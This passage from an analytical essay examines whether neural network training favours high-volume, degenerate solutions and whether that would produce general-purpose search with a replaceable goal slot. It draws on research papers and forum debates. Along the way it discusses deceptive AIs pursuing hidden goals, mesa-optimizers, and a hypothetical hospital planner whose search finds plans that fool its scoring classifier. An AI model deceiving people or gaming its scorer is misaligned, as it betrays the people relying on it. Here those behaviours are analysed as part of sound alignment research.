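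*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains why a large volume can lead to good generalisation. If the correct function occupies a millionth of parameter space, guess-and-check needs about a million guesses to find it. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has a chance of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion, of fitting 200 examples, so the chance that any of a million such guesses fits them is below one in 1,000.

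For gradient descent, Scherlis and Belrose split the odds of ending in region A rather than region B into two terms:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B]

Volume here means the chance that a random initialisation lands in the region. Density is the average factor by which training has raised the probability of points there. If training sampled from the Bayesian posterior, the density term would be zero for regions with equal training loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, and find it more plausible that the volume term is larger than the density term.

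### Random weights against trained weights

Guess-and-check quickly becomes too slow as the training set grows. With ten classes, random guesses label 30 images correctly about once in 10³⁰ attempts. In 2024, Peleg and Hein used guess-and-check with two classes and at most 32 training examples, and found that SGD generalised better. Yang and colleagues estimated volumes with a different method on larger datasets, and found that the most common solutions often did as well as or better than those from SGD.

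Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing. Each weight could only be +1 or −1, so the volume of a region was the number of networks in it. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and penalises combinations of training and test accuracy that many networks share. The penalties that make it visit all combinations equally often give the relative number of networks with each one.

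Among networks with the basic architecture that fitted 30 digits perfectly, the most common test accuracy was 28.5 per cent, compared with 58.7 per cent after gradient descent on the full training set. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. The gap narrowed in most cases as data grew, but it never closed, and the smallest gap at 600 digits was 5.4 percentage points. Volume therefore explained more of the generalisation as data grew, but it doesn't explain gradient descent's remaining advantage. These experiments don't measure λ, because weights with only two values can't vary continuously.

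For networks with continuous weights, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that how well a network generalises without gradient descent depends on its shape. They study matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices has to recover a hidden matrix from a few measurements. The alternative to gradient descent is guess-and-check, which draws random weights until some fit the measurements. Its performance falls to the level of chance as the layers get wider, but improves as the network gets deeper. Gradient descent generalises well in both cases.

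For example, suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 at the bottom left, and the network has to fill in the last entry. If the matrix has rank 1, that entry is 6. In a wide two-layer linear network with random weights, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms and the four entries are nearly independent, so knowing three of them barely helps to predict the fourth. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank 1, because repeated multiplication stretches one direction much more than the others. Deep networks that fit the three known entries therefore tend to put the last one near 6.

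The learning coefficient λ can't explain this preference. The loss fixes three entries, so λ is 3/2 for every exact fit, whatever the last entry is. The deep network's bias towards 6 comes entirely from the part of the volume that λ doesn't measure.

Experiments have found conflicting effects of both width and depth on the test accuracy of randomly sampled networks that fit the training data, as the table shows.

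| Study | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | No improvement | Worse overall |
| Alexander and colleagues | Falls to chance | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Better in five of six comparisons | Better in three of six |

Chiang and colleagues also found that guess-and-check improved with width. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) found that the most common solutions to a small spiral-classification task improved with depth. Pakman and colleagues widened only one layer, from 64 to 128 neurons, so their result doesn't contradict a proof about the large-width limit. It is hard to extrapolate from these results to a language model, which is both wide and deep.

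Similar test accuracy doesn't establish that training samples networks by volume. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks that had learned modular arithmetic, some sampled by volume and others trained with AdamW, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight and includes weight decay. After memorising new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75 per cent. The sampled networks' weight matrices also had higher effective rank, meaning their weights were spread across more independent directions. In linear networks, higher rank raises λ, so the solutions with the most volume at a given loss scale may not be the most degenerate.

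### Measuring the volume around one network

Sampling whole networks is impossible for language models, so Scherlis and Belrose estimate the local volume around a trained one. They choose a random direction and move along it until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount. If the distance is r and the network has N parameters, that direction contributes an amount proportional to r^N to the volume. They adjust this for the distribution of initial weights, because r can be infinite. With a million parameters, a direction whose r is 1 per cent larger contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much, so the few directions with the largest r determine the average, and a small sample will almost certainly miss them. To reduce this error, they use statistics the optimiser already collects to sample flatter directions more often, then correct for the extra sampling.

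One experiment tested the prediction that networks which generalise badly have smaller volumes. It compared a normally trained image classifier with one that learned its training pictures while an extra penalty pushed it to do badly on other pictures. The penalised classifier ended with a smaller local volume, although its volume had been larger for much of training.

In the language model Pythia 31M, the estimated volume shrank roughly as ε^(N/2), as if no parameter were free. The method can produce this exponent even when many parameters are free. Suppose half of a large network's parameters don't affect the loss and the other half each add a squared term to it. Almost every random direction includes some movement in the second half, so the distance r to the basin's edge is proportional to √ε, and the estimated volume, which scales as r^N, shrinks as ε^(N/2). The true volume shrinks as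 ε^(N/4). The estimate therefore gives little evidence about how degenerate Pythia is.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) tested whether training finds the larger of two known basins. A network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits reached 97.7 per cent test accuracy, and one trained on only 60 reached 67.5 per cent. Both fitted the 60 digits, but when loss was measured on those digits alone, the less accurate network had the larger basin. Across their image tasks, training on a given dataset found larger basins than those of networks trained on more data. This supports the idea that training favours larger basins, although the larger basins generalised worse here. On modular arithmetic and a task with spiral-shaped data, training sometimes found the smaller basin. The researchers suggest that such small basins may be numerous enough to have a larger total volume.

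They also found that basin volume shrank steadily during grokking as test accuracy rose. Cullen and colleagues had found that the LLC fell over the same transition in a different network. If both changes occur together, training moves towards a solution that is more degenerate but has a smaller basin at the measured loss scale. Basin volume at that scale then can't explain why training moves towards that solution.

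Local volume also failed to predict learning in an undated follow-up by EleutherAI. ReLU networks and GELU networks (GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU) had similar local volumes while learning modular addition, but more of the GELU networks grokked.

### Solutions near pretrained weights

Volume matters more if training starts close to many good solutions. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made small random changes to the weights of pretrained Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of changes that improved performance on a given task rose with model size. When enough of the changes helped, random search could replace further training. They sampled up to 5,000 altered models, kept the best 50 and took a majority vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat standard methods with the same training compute, but each question had to be run on all 50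 models.

The same search achieved almost nothing from random initial weights and failed with a small GPT-2 model. Gradient descent first had to reach a region where random changes help. Part of the benefit was superficial. On school mathematics problems, one model gained 19.0 percentage points from giving answers in the expected format and 12.3 from correcting wrong answers.

Changes that improved performance on one task tended to harm performance on others, so these neighbouring solutions were specialised. But each differed only slightly from the original model and probably kept most of its circuits, so their abundance doesn't show that separate circuits for each task take up more volume in parameter space than shared ones.

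### Small weights and short descriptions

Weight decay biases training in a way that doesn't depend on volume. In the comments on johnswentworth's post, Vendrov objected that it favours a small norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) rather than a short description. He cited a case in which weight decay slowly replaced memorisation with a general algorithm. Bushnaq replied that he had "some math that hints that those may be equivalent-ish statements". He reasoned that weight decay acts like a connection cost, which he expected to leave fewer independent features and a broader basin. Vendrov said that a rough equivalence would be a crux for him.

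Norm and description length can differ widely. The function y = 100x is about as short to write as y = x, but in a model with one weight its squared norm is 10,000 times as large. A solution with a lower norm can also have a higher λ. In a two-layer linear network, the smallest sum of squared weights for a given matrix is twice the sum of its singular values. This minimum is 20 for a matrix with a single nonzero singular value of 10, but only 8 for one with four singular values of 1. Weight decay therefore favours the second matrix, although its higher rank gives it a higher λ. Bushnaq's equivalence is more plausible when features have similar sizes, because the norm then depends mainly on the number of features.

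Weight decay can favour reuse even when λ does not. In a ten-task version of the earlier example, each task must triple its input xᵢ and has output (s + rᵢ)xᵢ, where s is a shared weight and rᵢ a private one. Every solution has ten effective parameters, so λ is the same for all of them. But the squared weights add up to 90 if each task uses only its private weight and to 9 if all use only the shared one. The sum is smallest, at about 8.2, when s ≈ 2.73 and every rᵢ ≈ 0.27, so weight decay favours solutions that rely mostly on the shared weight.

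### What remains if speed or path decides

Gradient descent reaches the same mostly shared solution without weight decay if all the weights start at zero. The shared weight moves ten times as fast as each private one. Saxe and colleagues found this advantage for shared paths, and it would remain even if volume had no effect on training. But it depends on small initial weights and on a network that can route each task through the shared part. The networks of Csordás and colleagues failed to learn such routing.

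The argument for modules depends more heavily on gradient descent favouring larger basins. It holds that separate modules keep each other's free directions from interfering, which increases the volume of a solution. But greater volume does not create a gradient towards that solution. If gradient descent has no volume bias, something else would have to favour modular solutions, such as faster learning or a penalty on connections.

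Gradient descent also favours the solution that reduces the loss soonest. This was the general solution in the in-context regression experiments, but in grokking it is memorisation. In both settings the network can later change its solution, so the first one it learns may not be the one it ends up with.

A lower λ is therefore least reliable as a predictor when comparing solutions of equal loss, which is the comparison the degeneracy argument relies on. Once a network has reached one of these solutions, no loss gradient leads it to the other. Noise or weight decay may still move it, but that depends on whether a low-loss route exists and how long training continues, and λ measures neither. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating catchments directly, by measuring how much of the initialisation distribution leads to a given trained behaviour. For a shared solution and a set of separate circuits,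 this would compare how likely training is to produce each one, instead of comparing their λ.

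## The argument for a general-purpose search with a goal slot

The argument for search began as an argument about simple policies. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper, starts with tasks on which only a very complex policy performs well. If training favours simple algorithms, it will favour a compressed form of that policy. One compressed form is a search, in which the network stores a procedure for finding the right behaviour instead of storing the behaviour for every situation. The paper calls a trained system that works this way a mesa-optimizer. Such a system can also pick up the important features of its environment while it runs, so training doesn't have to store them in advance. *Searching for Search*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the example of a chess program that looks ahead from the opening position. The program could be much shorter than a book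 of memorised openings and might still arrive at the same moves.

### From compact policies to volume

In 2022 johnswentworth claimed that a more compact policy, one that needs fewer parameters, takes up more volume in parameter space and is therefore easier for training to find. At a loss scale of 10⁻⁶, a planner that needed 3,000 fewer parameters than a set of circuits would have 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ times the circuits' volume, ignoring constant factors.

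In this argument, compactness leads to generality only if the training environment poses a wide variety of problems and the architecture can express a general solution. Under these conditions, compactness favours a few general parts over many specialised ones. Achieving a low loss requires the network to produce good plans for many goals, and the preference for a low λ influences how it produces them.

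Thane Ruthenis proposed another selection pressure in the comments. Agents often face situations they could not have memorised, and if failure is fatal, this selects directly for generality. johnswentworth agreed that the post should have included this. The pressure acts through the loss, so it could favour search even if search needed more parameters than its competitors.

Vendrov had already argued about the volume claim with Vladimir Nesov, who defended it. Vendrov pointed out that if a model is a single N × N matrix, most behaviours have no shorter description than the matrix itself. He allowed that matrices without an inverse might each take up more volume, but a random matrix almost certainly has an inverse, so the pressure towards simpler behaviour would be tiny. In fact, there is no such pressure in the earlier model y = Wx, because every matrix has the same λ.

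### Heuristics that serve many goals

An efficient search needs heuristics, rules of thumb that steer it away from most options. If every goal needed its own heuristics, a general search would have to store as many specialised parts as a set of separate circuits. johnswentworth replies that heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with little free time does well to choose a time slot first, whether they are planning a shopping trip, a meeting or a holiday. The same few constraints, such as time, money and the laws of physics, limit nearly every plan in a given environment.

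A system can also generate heuristics as it needs them. The best-understood method is problem relaxation, which means solving an easier version of the problem, with most of its constraints removed, and using the answer to guide the search for a full solution. For example, if A* ignores obstacles, the shortest route to a destination is a straight line, so it can estimate a route's length as the distance already covered plus the straight-line distance remaining. Say one partial route is 300 km long and ends 900 km from the destination, and another is 200 km long and ends 1,100 km away. The estimates are 1,200 and 1,300 km, so A* extends the first. The calculation is the same for any destination, so the destination is the content of a goal slot.

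Goal-independent heuristics remove an obstacle to general search, but they aren't a reason to expect it over circuits that share the same heuristics. A search can also cache its solutions to common subproblems, which johnswentworth expects to help with many goals, but a search that caches enough of them starts to resemble a collection of task-specific circuits.

### Subgoals and the goal slot

Recursion gives a more specific reason for a goal slot. A planner looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is a search problem of the same kind. If the planner accepts any pair of places, it can call itself on each part of the route. johnswentworth argues that this favours a search that can take new goals over an optimizer with one goal built in. According to *Searching for Search*, the incentive exists even if training only sets one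 final goal, because the subproblems have their own targets. Reusing the search saves parameters only if the architecture can run the same weights more than once.

This argument supports a fairly narrow goal slot. The slot has to accept the subgoals that arise during training, which for a route planner are places. It doesn't have to accept other kinds of goals, such as moderating an online debate, where straight-line distance is no help.

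### The cost of searching

Earlier in 2022, Vendrov had argued that gradient descent doesn't select for search, by which he meant evaluating candidates and returning the best. He thought the compression argument reflected the habits of programmers, who like short programs and often have computing time to spare. With no limit on computing, the shortest program that solves a problem is usually an explicit search. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. On average, it takes about 3.6 million shuffles to sort ten different items and 1.3 trillion to sort fifteen.

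A neural network can do only a fixed amount of computation in each pass. Vendrov imagined one with at most 50 serial steps and 100 million multiply-adds per step. If scoring one plan takes a million multiply-adds, this network can score at most 5,000 plans in a pass. With four options at each of ten moves, there are about a million possible plans, so the network could score only about one in 210. The same computation could instead be used to run a better policy that doesn't search.

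Vendrov's objection concerns the loss more than λ. Every solution in a given architecture has the same amount of compute per forward pass, so a planner that wastes compute makes worse plans. If its loss stays higher as a result, the degeneracy argument doesn't apply, because it assumes equal loss, and with enough data no saving in parameters can make up the difference. Vendrov allowed for exceptions such as randomised mazes, which offer few shortcuts for another policy to exploit. He thought a bias towards simplicity could be decisive in those cases.

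johnswentworth replied that critics were picturing "babble and prune", which generates whole plans and discards the bad ones. Efficient search mostly works on constraints and subproblems. In the example above, if the planner knows which position it should reach after five moves, it can search each half separately. That leaves 2 × 4⁵ = 2,048 half-plans, well within the budget. Leon Lang asked whether solving the subproblems doesn't still involve babbling. The answer was that babbling is fine once the subproblems are small enough, and that most of the work lies in making them small.

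What persuaded Vendrov to expect algorithms like A* inside networks, despite the computing they need, was the existence of general methods for generating heuristics.

### The exchange of 2024

Belrose and Pope (2024) directly criticise the idea of a goal slot in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, who had examined whether training would produce AIs that deceive people in pursuit of hidden goals. Carlsmith had described a picture, common in such discussions, of a "goal-achieving engine" separate from the slot that holds its goal. Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce this design, because training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. They also quote Beren Millidge, who argues that full separation is inefficient because the system has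 to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case it becomes useful for another, and can't specialise its algorithms to the problem at hand.

In the comments, johnswentworth replied that training a system as a whole can still make it modular, as evolution did with organisms. This answers the point about separately trained modules. The strength of Millidge's point depends on the number of training goals. Information about other goals is unnecessary if there is only one, but if there are thousands, separate circuits have to store that information too.

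No training output depends on information that matters only for goals absent from training, so the weights that would hold it are free to take other values. A planner may still handle some new goals with weights it uses for old ones, but degeneracy gives no reason to expect the planner to keep knowledge that only the new goals require.

Belrose and Pope also reject counting arguments, which infer that training will probably produce one kind of network because there are more networks of that kind than of others. Their counterexample is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. About 10^430,000,000 functions fit those examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers to most other sums. If counting arguments worked, the network would fail on new sums, but networks do generalise.

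johnswentworth agreed that this refutes a common version of the counting argument, but maintained that another version works. It relies on compression or singular learning theory, and so weighs functions by their volume in parameter space instead of counting them. If general-purpose search is a case of compression, the same reasoning favours goal slots. Belrose wrote elsewhere in the comments that the correct measure is the distribution from which training draws its initial weights, and that using it isn't really counting. The disagreement is then less about whether volume is the right measure than about whether search has a lot of it.

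Even in this version of the argument, the number of competitors matters. With a million data points, a planner with 1,000 fewer effective parameters has 10³⁰⁰⁰ times the posterior weight of any one set of circuits with the same loss, constants aside. But if the circuits could take either of two equally good forms in 10,000 places, there would be about 10³⁰¹⁰ such sets, which together would outweigh a single planner. The planner may also come in many forms. As the data grow, the planner's advantage over each set increases while the number of sets stays the same, so the planner eventually outweighs them all because of its lower λ.

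One of the essay's two authors replied that the compression argument seemed confused or plainly wrong. He or she asked for a rigorous definition of search and a reason to think that the biases of neural networks make search compressive. This author thought networks are biased either against search or only towards harmless forms of it.

johnswentworth conceded a good deal. He thought that nobody yet understood search or the biases of networks well enough to make a formal compression argument. He was also sceptical, with low confidence, that internal general-purpose search is compressive in current architectures, and he expected most of the danger from AI to come from importantly different ones. Current models did have some external search, he added, because they could imitate people thinking out loud, though in early 2024 it didn't work very well. This leaves much less of the argument standing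 for ordinary networks than the 2022 post suggested.

A later commenter asked whether singular learning theory supports general-purpose search, and how it supports a goal slot. Murfet had asked something similar under johnswentworth's post. He thought transformers might approximate Bayesian inference on the examples in their input, and wondered whether some general principle of Bayesian statistics makes search algorithms dominate the posterior. The free energy formula is not such a principle, because it doesn't determine a planner's λ.

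### Two definitions of search

When asked to define search, johnswentworth gave a behavioural definition, much like the one in his 2022 post, that depends only on which problems a system can solve. Someone had objected that an earlier wording would include lookup tables, and he answered that search excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. But a table that stores a route for every ordered pair among 1,000 places would cover 999,000 problems and behave the same as a route planner.

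A mechanistic definition requires the system to contain a search module that it reuses for different problems. johnswentworth connects the two definitions through recursion. People solve large, unfamiliar problems by splitting them up and applying the same problem-solving to each part, and he expects other systems that solve such problems to have a similar structure. The argument is more convincing for problems too large or too new to have a stored answer than for a limited set of routes.

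A reusable module does not have to compare candidates, which was Vendrov's test for search. For example, Gauss–Jordan elimination solves any suitable system of linear equations by direct calculation, without trying possible solutions. In the comments on johnswentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut gave the similar example of least squares, and preferred to keep the word "search" for processes that propose and weigh options.

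A system can also compare candidates without being general. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate N plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the one with the lowest risk. If N is 16, this is four bits of selection by the measure in *Searching for Search*. The system contains an explicit objective, but its behaviour depends just as much on which plans the language model tends to generate. Belrose and Pope conclude that an objective inside a system need not be the goal that best describes its behaviour.

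| System | Solves many stated problems | Reuses one module for them | Compares candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored routes | Yes | No | No |
| Gauss–Jordan elimination | Yes, linear ones | Yes | No |
| A* | Yes, route problems | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital planner | No | No | Yes |

The volume claim is about which mechanism a network contains. If a table of routes and A* return the same plans for every training problem, they have the same loss, and testing a network on those problems can't show which one it contains. The two may still differ in effective parameter count, and the compression argument depends on that difference.

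## Whether reuse favours search over its alternatives

In the argument from degeneracy, general-purpose search counts as maximal reuse because one planner serves every task. But a single goal-conditioned policy can also serve every task, without searching. It maps the current situation and a goal directly to an action, using features that are useful for all the goals. The gridworld agent that went straight to the cheese may have worked this way. So even if search has a lower λ than separate circuits, a shared policy's λ may be lower still.

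### Three designs for the same tasks

Take T kinds of task and three designs that fit them equally well in one architecture. The values of λ here are invented, and they include whatever weights each design leaves unused:

Separate circuits: λ = 100T

Shared policy without search: λ = 3,000 + 20T

Search with a goal slot: λ = 10,000 + 5T

The fixed costs pay for machinery that every task uses. For the policy, this means features of the environment and rules that turn them into actions. A search needs a model of what each action does, a way to generate and compare plans, and somewhere to keep unfinished ones. The per-task costs pay for whatever each further kind of task requires, such as the weights that put its goal into a usable form and any heuristics that only it needs. (In the inequality for sharing between tasks, these were the subroutine and the connectors.)

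| Kinds of task | Separate circuits | Shared policy | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 3,400 | 10,100 |
| 106 | 10,600 | 5,120 | 10,530 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 7,000 | 11,000 |
| 467 | 46,700 | 12,340 | 12,335 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 23,000 | 15,000 |

Search has a lower λ than separate circuits when there are more than about 105 kinds of task. But the shared policy has the lowest λ from 38 to 466 kinds, and search has the lowest only from 467. With 200 kinds of task and a million data points, the policy would have about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the posterior weight of search, ignoring constants, even though search would have far more than the separate circuits.

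The result depends on the fixed and per-task costs. Search overtakes the policy when T exceeds its extra fixed cost divided by its saving per task, which is 7,000/15 here, or about 467. If the policy's cost for each kind of task were 10 rather than 20, search would need more than 1,400 kinds of task to overtake it. If that cost were 5, search would never overtake it. If instead the fixed cost of search were 3,500, the policy would not be best for any number of tasks.

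Nobody has measured these quantities for a planner, and it isn't obvious how to count T. A thousand destinations are a thousand tasks if the network stores a route to each, but one kind of task if the same weights handle any destination.

### What makes the per-task cost high or low

Route planning shows how much the environment matters. For 1,000 places connected by 1,500 roads, a table that gives the next step for every start and destination has 999,000 entries. If the places form 25 regions of 40, each place can instead have signposts that give the next step towards each of the other 24 regions and each of the other 39 places in its own region. This makes 63 entries per place, or 63,000 in total, though some routes will be longer than necessary. A planner stores the 1,500 roads and a search procedure, so it is the most compact of the three unless the procedure takes more space than about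 61,500 signposts.

On an open grid, the rule "move so as to reduce the distance" reaches every destination. The policy needs no map, no table and no extra parameters for a new destination, so a search would only add machinery. Search therefore has the best chance of a lower λ in irregular environments, where no short rule picks out a good move. (These counts measure description length, which is only loosely related to λ, and the planner also needs an architecture that can run its procedure for long enough.)

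Earlier arguments mostly compared search with a single alternative. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a forum post, models an environment made of many instances, each needing a completely different policy. Optimisation power is measured in bits, each of which halves the remaining options. Training can use this power to tune the policy for every instance, or use some of it to build a search that does its own optimising when it encounters an instance.

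For example, suppose training supplies 10,000 bits, and a search that contributes 20 bits to each instance uses 4,000 of them. With 100 instances, tuning alone gives each one 100 bits, while search gives each one 80, of which 60 come from tuning with the remaining bits. With 1,000 instances, tuning alone gives each one 10 bits and search gives each one 26. The two are equal at 200 instances.

This is a clear example of a fixed overhead that becomes worthwhile when the environment is varied enough. But the model excludes shared policies, because it is built on the assumption that a policy that works in one instance is useless in another. If the instances had features in common, tuning for one would also help with others, and search would need more than 200 instances to become worthwhile.

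The preference for a few general parts that johnswentworth described doesn't favour search over a shared policy, which also has a few general parts. In a related forum thread, a commenter agreed with the compression argument but knew of no explicit evidence that search with simple objectives is less complex, as a neural network, than a bundle of heuristics. They expected search to emerge only from training on a very wide range of tasks, which fits the high fixed complexity of search in the example.

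### The slot and the search are separate

Even if reuse favoured search, that would not by itself show that a network has a slot where its goal can be replaced. A network can search with a fixed goal, and a goal-conditioned policy can take different goals without searching. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) requires a mesa-optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, but does not require the objective to be replaceable.

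If training never varies the goal, a slot earns nothing. Suppose a planner holds its goal as ten numbers g, and 50 neurons read them through a weight matrix W and biases b. The neurons receive

Wg + b

The training outputs can fix at most these 50 sums when g is constant. The 500 weights, 50 biases and ten goal numbers therefore contribute at most 50 effective parameters. A planner that sets W to zero and builds the goal into its biases has the same number of effective parameters, so λ doesn't favour either one.

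Training also does nothing to keep this slot usable. Replacing g with other numbers g′ changes the sums by W(g′ − g). Many different matrices W give the same outputs in training but different outputs when g′ replaces g. Writing a new goal into the slot might therefore produce a planner that pursues it, ignores it or no longer works.

If the training goals vary in all ten directions, the outputs can determine all of W as well as b, giving up to 550 effective parameters. The extra 500 raise λ by 250. At a million data points, they are worth having if they lower the loss by more than about 0.0035 nats per data point. Ignoring the goals would probably raise the loss by much more than that, so in this case the slot improves accuracy enough to justify the extra parameters.

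A fixed goal also allows heuristics to specialise. In another thread, a critic gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which combines search with heuristics tuned to judge whether a move is likely to win. With a different goal, such as one about its number of pawns, those heuristics and its stored endgame results would be useless. The search over moves could still run, but it would be much less effective. The board and the legal moves would stay the same, so this is a counterexample to the rule that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. The rule works better for goals of one type, such as the destinations of a route planner.

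#### Subgoals

The argument from recursion is a reason to expect a slot for the goal even if the final goal never changes. Another critic, discussing a proposal to align AI systems by replacing the goal of their search, asked why gradient descent wouldn't hardcode the concept of reward in place of whatever part of the network chooses the goals. johnswentworth answered that the search still has to call itself on new subproblems, and that the proposal would change only the outermost call's goal.

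So the network may need a slot for its subgoals and still have its final goal built in. A route planner trained only on journeys to Seattle could accept any intermediate town as a subgoal but always use Seattle as the goal of its outermost call. If someone replaced a subgoal with another town, the planner would visit that town and then continue to Seattle.

#### Goals that arrive with the input

If the final goal varies in training, the network can read it from the input each time. johnswentworth introduces general-purpose search with the example of Benito, whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. He did most such tasks only once. A person's goals can vary this widely, but Benito's came with the job, and each one stopped mattering when he had finished.

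A network that takes requests in this way holds each goal in its activations, which change with every input. Its λ includes the weights that read the request and act on it, but the goal itself adds no parameters. A lasting goal would have to persist in the weights or in some memory that the network keeps between requests. Training that rewards the network for carrying out each request gives it no need for such a goal, so the benefit of a changeable slot is no reason to expect one. (If a network does store a lasting goal, one goal may take more parameters than another.)

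### Goals generated from the situation

A further alternative, between a stored goal and a goal stated in the input, is a system made of many computations, each steering towards whatever earned reward in a certain kind of situation. In one forum thread, johnswentworth thought compression could probably rule out such a system, because a search with a few simple objectives would be much more compact.

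One commenter accepted the argument for search but applied the same reasoning to the goals. Just as a search generates plans instead of storing them, a network could store a generator that produces goals for the search to suit the situation. The network's behaviour would then change with its surroundings, much like the behaviour of the system johnswentworth wanted to rule out.

A defender of stored goals replied that this was only a difference in wording. A person who wants to win pursues different things in chess and in football, but "winning" still describes the goal behind both. Ordinary planning can turn a wish to be a winner into a wish to win this game, then into a wish to make a particular move, with no sharp line between choosing a goal and choosing a plan. The first commenter answered that a generator is different in kind from what it generates, just as a language model is not a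 collection of sentences.

The two sides were comparing the generator with different things. When someone asked why the generator would be simpler, the first commenter said it was simpler than memorising each goal individually. If a network needs a different goal in each of 200 situations and each goal takes 30 effective parameters, storing them all takes 6,000, far more than a generator with 1,000. But storing one goal takes only 30. If the planner can work out the other 199 from that goal, using knowledge it needs anyway, the generator takes more parameters.

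Whether reuse favours search depends on what training rewards. A player who wants to win can work out what to aim for in chess or football from the rules of each game. But an assistant might be rewarded for brief answers in one setting, thorough answers in another and jokes in a third, and no single purpose may explain all three. In that case, a generator could have the lower λ. Compression by itself doesn't favour one lasting goal over goals that depend on the situation.

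Belrose and Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that a network learns heuristics that different contexts activate, and that a goal is a label people may give to the resulting pattern of behaviour. Their account needs neither the stored goal nor the generator, and it fits the shared policy without search. It would be least plausible in an environment like the irregular road map, where heuristics for each context would take much more space than a planner.

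### When the designs don't fit equally well

The comparison of λ assumed equal loss, but an approximate search may fit the training data less well than heuristics tuned to it. The critic who mentioned Stockfish expected heuristics to multiply an algorithm's speed, not just add a little to it, so that a fully general algorithm often couldn't compete. johnswentworth mostly accepted this, but replied that such specialised systems wouldn't have general intelligence, and that general systems would matter most in the end. Their importance doesn't make training on a particular set of tasks any more likely to produce one.

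With 1,000 kinds of task, the example's search has a λ 8,000 lower than the policy's. By the free energy formula, this offsets an extra loss of about 0.11 nats per data point after a million data points, but only 0.00017 after a billion. With a billion data points, search would therefore be favoured only if it were almost exactly as accurate as the tuned policy.

Search can also have the lower loss, mainly on problems that the heuristics don't cover. With 200 kinds of task, its λ is 4,000 higher than the policy's. If one training example in 100 is such a problem and search saves half a nat on each, its average loss is 0.005 nats lower, and it is favoured over the policy beyond about 13 million data points. Problems that appear only after training don't contribute to this advantage, because they don't affect the training loss.

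Searching harder doesn't always help with new problems either. Belrose and Pope expect that if their hospital planner generated a huge number of plans, some would fool the classifier that scores them. One such plan might tell staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. If one plan in 10,000 fools the classifier into giving it the best score, the chance of choosing such a plan is about 0.16 per cent when the planner generates 16 plans and over 99.99 per cent when it generates 100,000.

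#### A policy with a little search

A network can combine a policy with search. One critic found it very plausible that a future model would consider ten plans, or even a million, and pick the best, but thought the result would depend mostly on how it generated them. Another commenter pointed out that a modest amount of selection is still valuable once the plans are reasonably good. If their quality follows a normal distribution and the model can score them accurately, the best of 100 plans is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

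In the earlier example, adding a scorer with a λ of 1,000 to the shared policy would give

λ = 4,000 + 20T

This combination has a higher λ than the policy alone but could have a lower loss. Its λ is lower than that of the full search when there are up to 400 kinds of task. It also compares candidates, so by some definitions it counts as a search. But changing the scorer's goal would only change which of the policy's suggestions it picked. If the policy had learned to suggest plans for one purpose, few of them might serve another.

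### The premises of the inference

The argument from reuse to a general-purpose search with a goal slot depends on every premise in this table except the last, which is needed only for the further claim that the system pursues a lasting goal.

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| At equal loss and with enough data, Bayesian learning favours a lower λ | Proved, under the assumptions of Watanabe's theorem |
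| Ordinary training has the same preference | Plausible, but experiments conflict |
| Sharing a subroutine lowers λ | Proved for simple cases with small connectors, copies that don't interact and unused weights that are free or absent |
| The network can run its planning weights as often as the search requires | Plausible for recurrent and looped networks and for transformers that write out their steps |
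| The same heuristics serve many goals | Plausible for goals of one type in one environment |
| Search fits the training data as well as the alternatives do | Plausible for varied problems with few shortcuts |
| Search has a lower λ than a shared policy without search | Unsupported |
| Varied goals or subgoals make a changeable slot useful | Plausible |
| The slot keeps the same goal from one occasion to the next | Unsupported |

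jacob_cannell, in a comment on johnswentworth's post, took a shorter route. Machine learning searches over circuits, these include general search algorithms, and such algorithms are often useful, so he found it nearly tautological that sufficiently trained systems would contain them. But the same circuits include shared policies and bundles of heuristics, which are often useful too. The argument makes search a possible outcome of training without making it more likely than its competitors.

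An experiment could test whether search has a lower λ than a shared policy. Researchers would train one architecture to find routes to different numbers of destinations, on both open grids and irregular maps, and estimate the LLC each time. If they plotted the LLC against the number of destinations for networks with the same design, the slope would show how much each destination adds to the LLC, and the intercept would show the part that doesn't depend on the number of destinations. Carroll and colleagues have measured something similar for in-context regression. For route finding, researchers would first have to establish which networks search and which only follow a policy.

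## Planners and heuristics found inside trained networks

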